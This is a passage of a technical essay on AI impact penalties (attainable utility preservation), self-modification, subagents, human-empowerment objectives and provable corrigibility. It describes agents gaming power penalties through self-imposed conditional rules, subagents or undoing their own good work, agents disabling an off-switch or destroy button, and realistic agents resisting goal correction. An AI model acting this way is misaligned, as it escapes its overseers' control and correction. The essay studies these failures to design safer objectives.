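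Armstrong complicated this diagnosis by pointing out that we can describe the same block in two ways, which matters for any repair. We can remove "south" from the set of actions, or we can leave the set alone and say that the robot is now in a state where moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. In the second description A never changes, so the robot counts as time-consistent, even though it does exactly what it did before, for the same reason. A comment on the earlier post made the converse point that putting the restriction inside the environment makes the reward depend on whether the agent has restricted itself, which intuitively nobody wants.

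So whether the robot is "time-inconsistent" depends partly on notation. The incentive to install the lock doesn't.

### When a limit is a real loss of power

A penalty on power is supposed to make agents give power up, so designers can't treat every self-imposed limit as a trick. For example, a robot that returns a master key has done what the designers wanted.

Suppose the robot beside the red button is also one move from a lever straight ahead, which the designers left off their list of auxiliary rewards. The next table gives the robot's attainable utility for the button and for the lever after various changes. The last column gives its attainable utility for the button if we also suppose that its program could be different from now on.

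| What the robot has done | Red button | Lever | Red button, with any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drained its battery, which takes seven turns to recharge | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Removed a leg, which takes two turns to refit | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Bolted its steering, which takes seven turns to undo | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.430 |
| Adopted a rule against turning for seven turns | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
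| Adopted a rule to stop for seven turns if it ever heads for the red button | 0.430 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drained battery is a real loss because it affects the lever as much as the button, and no change of program would get around it. The measurement already allows for recharging, so draining a battery that takes one turn to recharge would count as a much smaller loss.

The removed leg is also a real loss if it is left unused. In one of Armstrong's examples, however, the agent gives its legs to the second system. The agent is then weaker, but the pair may not be, so we can't say how much power was lost without knowing whose abilities to count. A test for real losses may therefore have to consider a second system, even though an agent can restrict itself without one.

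Bolted steering is harder to judge. The robot can't touch the red button quickly, so designers who cared only about that button should be satisfied. But auxiliary rewards are usually a sample meant to represent power in general. That works as long as the robot's abilities rise and fall together, as they plausibly do during ordinary work. They are much less likely to do so under a limit that the robot chose *because* it lowers the values measured for the sampled rewards. Such a limit can leave other abilities untouched, as the lever shows.

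The rule against turning is in the robot's program, so it is part of the robot's policy and not a loss in the relevant sense. If we change the policy but keep the rule, we treat part of the policy as part of the world.

The condition in the last row's rule is never met in practice, because the robot was never going to head for the red button. But it is met whenever somebody calculates the robot's attainable utility, because the calculation supposes that the robot goes there. The rule therefore changes the result. A rule to stop if the floor floods would hardly change it, because floods are about as rare in the calculation as in the building. An unconditional rule against turning would hinder the robot when its work required a turn, but the rule in the last row never interferes with its work. Similarly, Armstrong's most extreme subagent, the one that contains the agent, has promised to obey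 the agent only in circumstances that will never occur.

*Ulysses Revisited* (2009), a study of why people restrict their own future choices, lists several ways they do it: removing options, making them more costly, delaying them, and avoiding the knowledge that they exist. The robot's timed lock is a delay. Ignorance would also work if the robot calculates the penalty from its own map of the floor, because it could erase the button from the map. The button would stay off the map until the robot next looked to its side.

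### Counting the options the robot used to have

The natural repair is to calculate the robot's power over the policies it could have followed *before* it adopted the limit. If Π₀ is that earlier set, the new attainable utility is

V⁰(s) = max over π in Π₀ of v(s, π)

Π₀ still contains "step aside and touch the button" after the robot adopts a rule against turning. The figure is 0.9 and the excess power is again 0.470, so the robot gains nothing from the rule. The conditional rule fails in the same way. This fits Armstrong's diagnosis, because the penalty no longer depends on which actions the robot still allows itself.

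A comment on his follow-up proposed something close to this, in which a calculator outside the agent computes the penalty as though the agent had accepted no constraint. If the calculator instead took the agent's commitments into account, the comment warned, the agent could announce that it will follow whichever policy achieves its goals with the smallest penalty. A calculator that relied on this announcement would exclude every other policy, and the penalty would again depend on a forecast.

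The repair has to distinguish limits from ordinary changes, and Armstrong's two descriptions of the block make this difficult. If the rule against turning is a missing action, Π₀ restores the action. If the rule is a state in which turning has no effect, Π₀ contains the instruction to turn, but the instruction does nothing and the figure stays at the value the robot gave it. A designer could use the first description for every limit, but then the drained battery would also become a set of missing actions. The figure would return to 0.9, and the robot would incur a penalty of 0.470 a turn for power it has really lost.

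The literature on commitment suggests a rough test. According to Verbeek (2007), Jon Elster's definition requires, in part, that someone who commits herself act so that her later alternatives are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had, with some gone and none new. (Committing in a Cartesian frame, by deleting rows from the agent's table, has the same form.) The test correctly excludes a robot that swaps its broom for a mop, because the swap adds options as well as removing them. But it includes the drained battery as well as the rule against turning, and it is easy to evade. If a robot fits itself with a bell while locking its steering, it can now ring the bell, so its new alternatives are not a subset of the old ones.

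Π₀ also can't be fixed on the robot's first day, because it would then omit everything the robot later becomes able to do. It has to grow with each new ability, but if nothing is ever removed from it, measured power can never go down. Suppose the robot downloads a driving program that would let it cross the room in one turn, so its attainable utility is 0.9 wherever it stands. If it then deletes the only copy, the old option still counts, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.470 a turn forever, a discounted total of 4.70 at γ = 0.9. It would incur the same total by keeping the program, so the penalty gives it no reason to delete the program.

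Letting old options fade is a compromise. If their weight shrinks by a tenth each turn, the total penalty is 0.470 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 2.47, and a robot that gives up the program reduces its penalty by a little under half. A robot that merely adopts a rule against using the program gets the same reduction. Fading rewards real and apparent losses of options equally, whatever the rate.

People also impose some limits. If an owner fits a robot with a speed governor but the penalty still counts the robot's old top speed, the governor would not lower the penalty. The designers could make the penalty take account of limits that people impose, but they would then have to decide who imposed each limit, including when the robot had suggested the governor.

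### A model of an agent that chooses its next policy

In most reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the world and leave the agent's program alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, drop that restriction. In their model each action has two parts,

a = (ǎ, π′)

where ǎ is something the agent does in the world and π′ is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that names its present policy every time never modifies itself. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers, since it can install any policy that has a name at any moment.

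Such an agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent uses its present goal but predicts its later actions as if it had installed no new policy. A *realistic* agent uses its present goal and predicts that whichever policy it installs will control its later actions.

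Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it change its own goal to one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident. The realistic agent declines, because a later self that scores every result equally would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also chooses optimally by the original goal. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) required that an agent modify itself only for a strict improvement, a condition the newer proof does not need.

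The theorem assumes *modification independence*, which means that the agent's goal depends only on what happens in the world and not on which policies the agent has installed. This assumption explains the apparent conflict between the theorem and the robot's timed lock, a self-modification that leaves the designers worse off. Whether a penalized robot satisfies the assumption depends on how one calculates its attainable utility.

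Suppose the robot beside the red button has installed a policy that never turns. The realistic method gives the red-button reward a value of zero, because the installed policy will never collect it. The penalty then depends on the installed policy, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The ignorant method gives a value of 0.9, because the calculation lets the robot follow any policy from here on. The penalty then depends only on the state of the world, so the assumption holds and the robot can't gain by changing its program. (The theorem takes rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer would have to rescale the total.) The robot should therefore use the realistic method to plan its task, but the designers should use the ignorant method to measure its power. This amounts to the repair by earlier options with a fixed set of policies, and it works for limits that exist only in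 the program.

It removes the agent's incentive to limit its future policy but does not rule such limits out. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only the events that actually occur under the agent's own choices, so a later policy may act badly in situations it should never reach. For example, the robot could adopt a rule about what to do on the way to a red button that it never approaches. The theorem allows this change because it doesn't affect what happens, but attainable utility, calculated realistically, depends almost entirely on such rules.

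A designer could instead penalize self-modification directly, but this might also discourage useful changes, such as one that lets the agent make the same decisions with less computing. Everitt and colleagues were glad not to need such a penalty, because it may be hard to write a goal that permits only useful modifications. However, their realistic agent will resist if the designers got the original goal wrong and want to change it.

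The model also strictly separates the program from the world. Bolted steering and a missing leg belong to the world, so the ignorant method counts both as losses, which is right for the leg but doubtful for the bolt. Modification independence also assumes that what the agent observes can't depend on which policy it has installed. This excludes a second machine that reads the robot's program and reacts to it, but not one that watches the robot's movements and blocks its way whenever it turns towards the button. A robot restrained this way, as Ulysses was by his companions, still has every policy it started with, but both methods count the blockage as a loss because the second machine is part of the world.

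## Penalties designed to work without a definition

Turner hoped that a clean definition of the agent's own power would remove the need to decide which other systems are its subagents. In 2020 he proposed a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) with this aim. It uses no separate auxiliary rewards and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to do its own task.

### Penalizing the agent for getting better at its task

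Turner started from a version of AUP whose only auxiliary reward is for survival, which is 1 on every turn the agent is switched on. An agent that gathers resources or avoids shutdown gets better at staying on, so this reward is a fairly good stand-in for power. But an agent might become far more capable at its own task without getting measurably better at surviving, and the penalty would then miss the power the agent has most reason to seek.

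His solution was to use the task reward, R, as the auxiliary reward too. An agent can't become better able to earn R without its attainable utility for R going up. Write V_R(s) for that attainable utility in state s, and V_AUP(s) for the most the agent could earn after subtracting the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so no policy earns more after the subtraction than before it, and therefore

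V_AUP(s) ≤ V_R(s)

in every state. If designers can keep V_R down, they also keep down how well the agent can do by its penalized goal. The bound is only a ceiling, though, and Turner acknowledged that V_AUP can still rise as far as V_R.

With R in place of the auxiliary reward, the AUP penalty for action a is

λ · | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅) | / Q_R(s, ∅)

Q_R includes the reward from the present turn, so this formula penalizes the agent for earning reward as well as for gaining power. Turner replaced Q_R in the numerator with the expected value of the next state. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this leaves the present turn's reward unpenalized, so the change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab reward one turn at a time.

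The denominator was also a problem, because it makes the penalty smaller as the agent gets more powerful. Turner thought the last gains were the alarming ones. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the possible reward by being useful and taking basic precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. He therefore divided by V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅), which is what the agent loses by idling for one turn. (If it loses nothing, it should do nothing.) Finally, he dropped the penalty on decreases, since a cautious agent will often choose plans that earn less than the best one. The result is his equation 5:

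penalty = λ · max( E[V_R(s′) | a] − E[V_R(s′) | ∅], 0 ) / ( V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅) )

where s′ is the next state.

Suppose the robot's own task is to touch the red button, eight moves away. A step towards it leads to a state worth 0.478, and standing still leads to one worth 0.430, so the numerator is 0.048. The denominator is 0.430 − 0.387 = 0.043, so the penalty is 1.11λ, and it is the same for each of the eight steps. Turner said that the penalty is generally no more than λ. It is slightly higher here because of the discount factor, since 1/0.9 is 1.11.

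He tried the formula on Correction, a small grid world in which the agent can disable its off-switch on the way to a goal square. The earlier AUP agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Nearly all its penalty came from finishing, which ended the level and eliminated every auxiliary value. The penalty was about λ, so the agent had a net gain as long as the reward of 1 exceeded it. With equation 5, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less.

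The apparent eightfold improvement in the threshold is hard to judge because λ multiplies different quantities in the two formulas. Equation 5 doesn't penalize the agent for finishing the level, but it does penalize it for following the best route there. Turner presented the trial as a sanity check and left open whether the formula leads to mild behavior in more complex worlds.

The new penalty handles some of Armstrong's examples. If a second system held down the agent's attainable task reward to keep the penalty low, it would also stop the agent from earning more of that reward. Turner asked why an agent would ever build such a system.

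Armstrong and a commenter called Ofer found a different weakness, in how the formula measures inaction. Because the formula keeps the stepwise baseline, it can penalize a second system only while the agent is setting that system up. But equation 5 compares each step of that work with only a one-turn pause, so it may show no gain at any step even when the whole project adds a great deal of power.

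Turner accepted that this problem remained, but said that people had often declared AUP doomed because of a problem that turned out to be a fault in one design choice. By Laplace's rule of succession, he'd therefore be surprised if this one were fatal. After five solved problems out of five, the rule gives a 6/7 chance that the next is solvable. But the rule assumes the problems are alike, and one that remains after every repair so far probably isn't like the others. Turner granted that its persistence was evidence of difficulty, but didn't think it was strong evidence.

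Krakovna objected to the design even for an agent working alone. She expected that setting the task reward against a penalty on the same reward would produce an agent that either does nothing or maximizes its reward, depending on λ. In the button example, λ affects whether the robot walks to the button, but no value of λ makes it more careful on the way. A robot that starts eight moves away earns 0.430 for reaching the button and incurs a discounted penalty of 6.33λ, so it walks straight there if λ is below 0.068 and otherwise stays put. At λ = 0.1, it stays put, while a robot that starts five moves away walks straight to the button.

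She also objected that the new penalty can't prevent side effects, even in principle. She gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape, because that doesn't make it better at its job. She thought a trial in one grid world was far too little evidence.

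Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the idea behind the formula was coherent. He didn't know what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it, unless it meant being short-sighted. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel supplier with fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions, but he didn't have a full answer. Shah still liked the older AUP, because random auxiliary rewards are a good proxy for power except in strange circumstances or when an agent tries hard to get around them. He thought the new version had lost most of that benefit.

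Turner was optimistic partly because he conjectured that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. If the conjecture holds, designers only need the penalty for any catastrophic plan to be much larger, say ten times larger, than the penalty for the most disruptive plan they would accept. They could start with a high λ and lower it slowly until the agent did something useful, which would happen well before a catastrophic plan became worthwhile. This would also answer Armstrong and Levinstein's fear that one small reduction in λ could take an agent from idle to dangerous.

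The margin disappears if some catastrophic plan has a measured penalty of zero. Setting λ differently wouldn't help, even with the continual adjustment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, because zero multiplied by any λ is zero.

In reply to Krakovna and Shah, Turner conceded that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. For extremely capable systems, he remained slightly more optimistic about this approach than about others, but he agreed that it was unsuitable where the main concern is side effects. He has since added a warning that the whole argument depends on treating a reward function as the agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception.

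Equation 5 also depends on the assumption that a subagent's abilities are dangerous only when they serve the agent's task. If the first robot's job is to sweep the floor, the formula has no term for the red button, so it doesn't measure the second robot's position beside the button. By Turner's reasoning, this is harmless because the first robot has no use for the button. But a second robot with a faulty program, or one that a stranger took over, could use its abilities for something else.

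### Comparing the world with one in which the agent never ran

Designers don't have to decide whose abilities to count if the penalty doesn't measure abilities. Twenty billion questions is one such penalty, and with the inaction baseline it works the same way whichever machine changes the world.

This penalty measures only what happens, so designers who choose it assume either that a subagent's unused abilities will stay unused or that the agent can predict when they won't. The penalty partly accounts for risk because it uses expected values. If the second robot has a 10% chance of turning aside, the expected number of touches rises by 0.1. But the 10% is the agent's own estimate, and nobody else may be able to check it.

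The most serious problem is that the incentive that made agents put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt applies to every good effect of the task. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for mending a burst pipe. The cellar would have flooded without the robot, so a dry cellar, undamaged furniture and an owner with money left over all differ from the baseline. Together they might add a penalty of 0.05 a turn, which at γ = 0.9 totals 0.5 if it continues forever. If the robot lets the water back in one turn after collecting its reward, it incurs only the first 0.05, so it gains 0.45 by undoing its own work.

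The designers could instead reward the robot for each turn the cellar stays dry. This gives it a reason to leave the pipe mended, but it still has a reason to cancel the later effects of a dry cellar. If the owner saved $500 on a new floor, the robot could bring his bank balance closer to the baseline by costing him $500 in some other way. Exempting the bank balance as well wouldn't help for long, because the owner will use the money and that will have further effects.

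*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline to avoid penalizing an action more than once, which also removes the robot's incentive to flood the cellar. But that baseline has no effect once a subagent is acting. A designer who wants a subagent's later actions to count has to keep comparing the world with the one in which the agent never ran, and that comparison restores the incentive.

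A more radical change is to ask whether the world is better than the baseline instead of how different it is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of a baseline and notes that research on side effects uses it to measure impact and constrain behavior, not to evaluate performance. It also mentions a related 2021 proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. A dry cellar counts in the robot's favor under such a standard. But the standard requires a measure of performance good enough to recognize a catastrophe, and Armstrong and Levinstein invented their penalty to avoid having to write one.

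The comparison also gets harder as time passes. After a year, the agent has to estimate what the whole year would have been like without it, including which other machine the owner would have bought. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues more broadly that AUP and reachability measures are limited to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the states of the environment to be observable. This objection is weaker against expected values, which an agent can estimate from partial information, but those estimates get worse as the agent's surroundings get more complicated.

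### Measuring what people can do

Apart from his doubts about Turner's equations, Shah questioned, like Filan, whether AUP would protect people's abilities by limiting the agent's. It would do so only if an agent with little power left everyone else roughly as capable as before, and Shah doubted that would happen unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's abilities directly. A goal g is any set of states that a person h might want to reach, and V_h(s, g) is the discounted probability that she reaches it from state s. Her power, in bits, is

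W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

with ζ greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. At ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If each of her two choices is instead a coin toss between two outcomes, making four possible outcomes in all, she has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this measure of human power the robot's objective rather than a penalty on another task. The robot tends to choose actions that increase people's power over time, with extra weight on those who have the least. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a person from part of the floor, and the robot didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure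 as a constraint, so that a robot with another task could not let human power fall below its starting level, but they warn that there may be no plan that satisfies it.

This reverses the incentive that made it so harmful to count the woman behind the crates as a subagent. When the robot clears her way to the red button, her figure for reaching it rises from 0.590 to 0.9, so the robot has a reason to help her.

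Heitzig and Potham also calculate what the woman can achieve given the policy the robot will actually follow, whereas AUP takes a maximum over the robot's policies. If the robot could lock her out of the room but never will, her figure is still 0.9, the same as if the door had no lock.

In the 2025 version, her choices in the model do depend on what the robot might do, because she expects the worst action it hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment. Suppose she can reach the button in two moves through a door the robot could shut, or in four by another route. Without a commitment, she takes the longer route, and her figure is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If the robot commits to leaving the door open, she takes the shorter one, and her figure rises to 0.9² = 0.810. Heitzig and Potham say they assumed she expects the worst in order to encourage commitments, not because people really think like that. In the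 2026 version, they use a more general model of human behavior, in which people respond to what the robot has done but can't see its policy.

Neither version limits an AI's power, which is a problem for anyone who wants such a limit. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance through research whose results only it can understand. They also analyze a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless people depend on it too much or are too likely to use the buttons. But for most settings of the model it will disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. Turner and his colleagues kept the gains part of their penalty largely to prevent that sort of behavior.

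Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as the model measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply is fair if the model is accurate, though they worry that training could produce one that is convenient but inaccurate, especially about how people behave.

They also suggest a modification that is directly relevant to subagents. To keep people from depending on the robot, designers could make it assume a small probability that it will start acting at random, or even minimizing human power. What the robot *could* do would then matter. Suppose it is standing where it could lock the woman out for good, and it assumes a 1% chance that it will. Her figure drops from 0.9 to 0.891, which gives the robot a reason to stand somewhere else.

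But suppose a second robot is standing by the lock while the first is across the room. The model contains one robot and some people, so the second robot is part of the world, with a fixed policy, and her figure stays at 0.9. To cover the second robot, designers would have to specify which machines might also start to misbehave. If they specify "those for which the first robot is responsible", they need a definition of subagent again. Even without the modification, the approach needs a definition of "human". Heitzig and Potham expect that to become a problem in very large settings, although a list of people is surely easier to write than a list of subagents.

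Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, do let another machine's conduct vary. They were interested in teams of learning agents in which the failure of one member could ruin the result for everyone. They define the power of player j over player i as the most that j could reduce i's expected reward by changing its action for one turn:

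power(i, j) = U_i(everyone follows their policy) − min over a_j of U_i(j takes action a_j now, then everyone follows their policy)

Each player then maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. In one of Li and Dennis's examples, a player can earn 3 by a method that lets the other player take all of it away, or 2 by a safe method. The risky method is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that a stable set of policies always exists for this kind of objective. In a simulated kitchen, their trained agents gave up some reward to reduce the power of others.

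If the woman is one move from the button and the second robot can block her for one turn, the block would make her lose 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The measure counts this possible loss regardless of who built the second robot or how it is programmed.

| Measure | Whose abilities it counts | Policy it assumes for the AI | Policy it assumes for a second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | The AI's | Any policy | The actual one |
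| Heitzig and Potham | People's | The actual one | The actual one |
| Li and Dennis | Each player's ability to harm another | Any action for one turn | Any action for one turn, if it is listed as a player |

The definition considers one player at a time. If a gate closes only when two robots push it together, neither robot has any power over the woman under this definition, although together they could shut her out. To measure their combined power, designers would have to let both robots' actions vary at once, as in joint excess power. With more than two players, Li and Dennis average the power that the others hold, so adding two harmless players would reduce an average of 0.09 to 0.03. They leave the best way of combining the players' powers to later work.

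The modeler also has to list the players and their possible actions. Adding up everyone's power over the woman and subtracting the total in the inaction baseline would cancel out a neighbor's machine, which appears in both totals, but it would not single out the first robot's contribution. If the robot mended a roof and a friend of the woman moved in under it, the friend's power over her would count too. Causal ancestry had the same difficulty with bystanders.

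### Passing the agent's values on

Designers could control what kind of subagent an agent can create instead of measuring the subagent's power. A widely used list of five conditions for corrigibility, from 2015, already requires any subagents to obey shutdown commands. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that satisfy all five conditions, but it also shows a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

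Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the requirement part of the act of creation. On each round of his model, an assistant can act, ask a human for approval, or shut down. One possible action is spawn(θ), which starts a new process whose policy comes from θ, a piece of source code, a set of network weights or a prompt. The state of the world then has two parts,

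S = (S_env, Θ)

where S_env is the environment and Θ is a list of descriptions of all active subagents.

Under Nayebi's definition, an assistant is corrigible if it meets four conditions on every round. It shuts down when asked. It doesn't interfere with its off-switch or do anything expected to weaken human control more than inaction would. Every subagent it spawns meets these requirements on all future rounds, including the requirement about subagents. It pursues its task within those limits.

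To produce this behavior, Nayebi gives the assistant five separate rewards, for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. He sums them with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅, spaced so that success at the task can't compensate for a failure in any of the other four.

His Theorem 3 bounds the probability that, over a fixed number of rounds, the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. It allows for small errors in the learned rewards and planning. But it assumes that spawn copies the parent's values into the subagent, so it doesn't derive subagents' good conduct from a weaker assumption. The bound also covers only the parent's own failures. If each of 100 subagents had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be nearly 10%.

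The theorem also needs wide margins between the weights, so that no later reward can make up for a lapse now. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total the five rewards could reach in one round. In the longer *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which contains the proofs, Nayebi says that this is possible at best for γ below 1/3, and that larger values of γ require clipping the rewards.

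His conditions appear to require an even smaller γ. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because three other weights are larger than α₄. So α₄ has to exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward eight moves away is worth about 0.00000002, compared with 0.430 at γ = 0.9, so without clipping the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted assistants.

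Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the values of an assistant or a subagent. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program eventually stops, which no general procedure can answer. For any program P, one can build an agent that does something forbidden if P stops and otherwise stays idle. A perfect test for forbidden behavior would then reveal whether P stops, so no such test can exist.

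This rules out a universal test but not a proof about one particular agent, and designers can still limit themselves to agents they know how to check. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept that restriction. He proves instead that checking for violations within a limited number of rounds is feasible. For the second robot beside the red button, that would mean checking whether it misbehaves in, say, the next thousand moves. This check is useful but doesn't cover what the robot could do with a different program.

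The model needs no method for detecting subagents, because every subagent is in Θ from the moment the assistant creates it. This works for software that the assistant launches through an official command. A robot it buys, an employee it hires or a boulder it pushes belongs to S_env and receives no values, so Θ omits it, just as a log of worker processes would.

The low-impact reward compares the expected values of some auxiliary quantities after the assistant's action with their expected values after one passive step. It uses the assistant's beliefs, so it doesn't need a fully observable world. But it also has a stepwise baseline, which leaves the same gap. When the assistant is idle, the comparison shows no difference, even if another machine is at work.

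Nayebi's better safeguard is deference. The assistant earns its most heavily weighted reward only by asking for approval before it acts, so a human could refuse the purchase of the second robot whether or not it was classified as a subagent in the model. But the human has to know what she is approving. In the longer version, Nayebi notes that even a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and he relies on the low-impact reward to cover such cases. If she sees only a request to buy a parcel carrier, she has to work out that it will pass within one move of the button.
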